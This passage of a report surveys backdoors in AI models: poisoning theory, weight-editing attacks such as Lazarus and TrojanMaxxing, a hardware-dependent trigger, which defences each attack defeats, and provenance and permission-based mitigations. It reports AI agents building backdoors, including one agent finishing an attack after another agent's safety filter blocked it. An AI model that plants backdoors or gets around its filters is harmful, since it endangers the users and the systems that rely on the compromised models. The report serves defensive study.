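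An attacker who can only poison training data cannot use the strongest of these constructions. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If a model can learn this rule from labelled examples, a defender with equally many examples can learn it by running the same training. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the attacker's training will also fail.

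Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the rule was a hard cryptographic problem.

The defender needs correctly labelled examples of triggered and untriggered inputs, which someone who has just downloaded a model does not have. The proof also does not cover attackers who write the trigger rule directly into the weights or tamper with the randomness used in training.

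### Backdoors made by editing weights

Lazarus, an attack by Zeng and colleagues, edits a model's weights without cryptography by reusing neurons that are almost never active in ordinary use. The trigger can be a date, a keyword or an error message, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*. In one demonstration, an agent worked normally on a web server for three turns, then tried to download and run an outside script when the server returned a "connection refused" error.

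Microsoft's Dimitris Papailiopoulos told Claude to investigate whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it. TechRadar reports that Claude discovered much of the technique by itself.

In *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026), AI agents carried out the whole attack. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 edited models that take both images and text. Three of these models check pictures for harmful content and two read text in pictures. The agents also designed the triggers, which changed no pixel by more than 4 brightness levels out of 255.

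The attacks succeeded 93% to 100% of the time on the content checkers and 78% to 100% on the text readers. Clean performance on the content checkers changed by about one percentage point at most. Some attacks changed as little as 0.0003% of the weights, and each cost less than $30 in model fees. The Mythos agent's safety filter stopped its attack on one content checker, but Opus completed an attack on the same model.

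AI agents can also look for such edits. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier agents can identify the unusual weights that Lazarus leaves. An agent used by Dabholkar and colleagues flagged every backdoored model by inspecting the weights, with no false alarms. However, the second test covered only five kinds of model. The attacking agents also had no reason to disguise their edits, because their only goals were to preserve clean behaviour and make the trigger work.

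### The same weights on different hardware

In November 2026, the security company CertiK demonstrated a model that behaves differently on different computers. *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes sending the greeting "hello Mr Andersen" to a coding agent. The agent opened the Calculator program when the model ran on a Mac, but only replied politely when it ran on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor. The two weight files had the same hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file.

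The difference comes from how the two machines handle extremely small numbers. CertiK doubled 4,096 numbers of size 2^−130 on both. Every time, the Mac returned zero and the A100 returned the correct answer. Such errors are normally harmless, but CertiK trained the model so that they changed its decision to run a command.

In the two-weight example, this is as if b were 1 on one computer and 0 on the other. A defender who tests the model on the wrong computer could try every possible prompt and never activate the backdoor.

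The table shows how these three attacks undermine earlier defences, judging by how each method works.

| Defence | Assumption | Attack that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner for language models | The model has memorised poisoned examples and will reproduce them | Lazarus needs no poisoned dataset |
| BAIT | Training has linked each token of the target text to the next | Lazarus can produce the tokens without these links |
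| Clean fine-tuning | Clean data changes the weights that the backdoor uses | Lazarus and TrojanMaxxing can use inactive neurons, which clean data hardly changes |
| Neural Cleanse and DECREE | The trigger is a small, fixed pattern | The TrojanMaxxing trigger is faint and can vary with the picture |
| Mudjacking | A trigger copied from one picture works on others | The TrojanMaxxing trigger may not work when copied |
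| Any test on a different computer | The same weights always behave in the same way | CertiK's model behaves differently on a Mac and an A100 |

Pruning may be more useful here than it was against SAM2, because these attacks often use inactive neurons, but it could still worsen the model's performance on rare, legitimate inputs.

Even when the scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues works, it does not repair the model. AI News notes that the main option is to discard a flagged model.

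### Measures outside the model

Since no scan can prove that a model is safe, defenders also need to know where it came from and to limit the damage it can do.

A developer can sign a model file so that users can check who released it and whether anyone has changed it since. Checking the signature would reveal a Lazarus edit made in a compromised storage system after signing, but not one made earlier in the development pipeline, because the developer would unknowingly sign the backdoored file. A signature also cannot show that a model will behave the same way on every computer, so CertiK advises testing the model on the hardware that will run it.

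Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends comparing each checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after every update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, whereas Lazarus makes large changes to a few groups of weights. The comparison works best when the copy should be identical to the original, because any difference is then a reason to reject it.

Comparing a model with its original release is less conclusive if the model has been fine-tuned. A backdoor planted by fine-tuning on poisoned examples may look much like honest training, and the sparse-secrets theorem shows that a defender can see every change and still be unable to tell what the changes do. Compression also alters most of the weights, although a user who knows the settings could compress the original in the same way and compare the results. If the original release has a backdoor, an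 exact match only confirms that the copy has it too.

Records of training data allow a developer to trace a suspicious example to its source, remove other data from that source and retrain. But 250 poisoned documents are easy to miss in a pretraining corpus, and the records don't cover later edits to the weights. If a model learned from a backdoored teacher, its records may also look harmless, because some triggers survive distillation on ordinary data. The records are only as reliable as whoever keeps them. Cryptographic proof of the training run would give stronger assurance, but the 2022 result shows that it would also have to cover the random numbers used in training.

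Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in an isolated environment, restricting outgoing network traffic and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. These limits do not depend on finding the backdoor. Blocking unknown servers, for example, would stop both the script download in the Lazarus demonstration and the password theft in the experiments by Zhan and colleagues.

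An agent can still misuse the permissions it has, for example by writing insecure code into a project it is supposed to edit. A person who approves hundreds of commands a day may overlook a malicious one. Limiting permissions does not help when the model's answer is itself the harm, as when a content filter labels a violent picture safe. A social network that relies on this filter would need another check, such as a second filter from an unrelated developer or human review of a sample of approved pictures.
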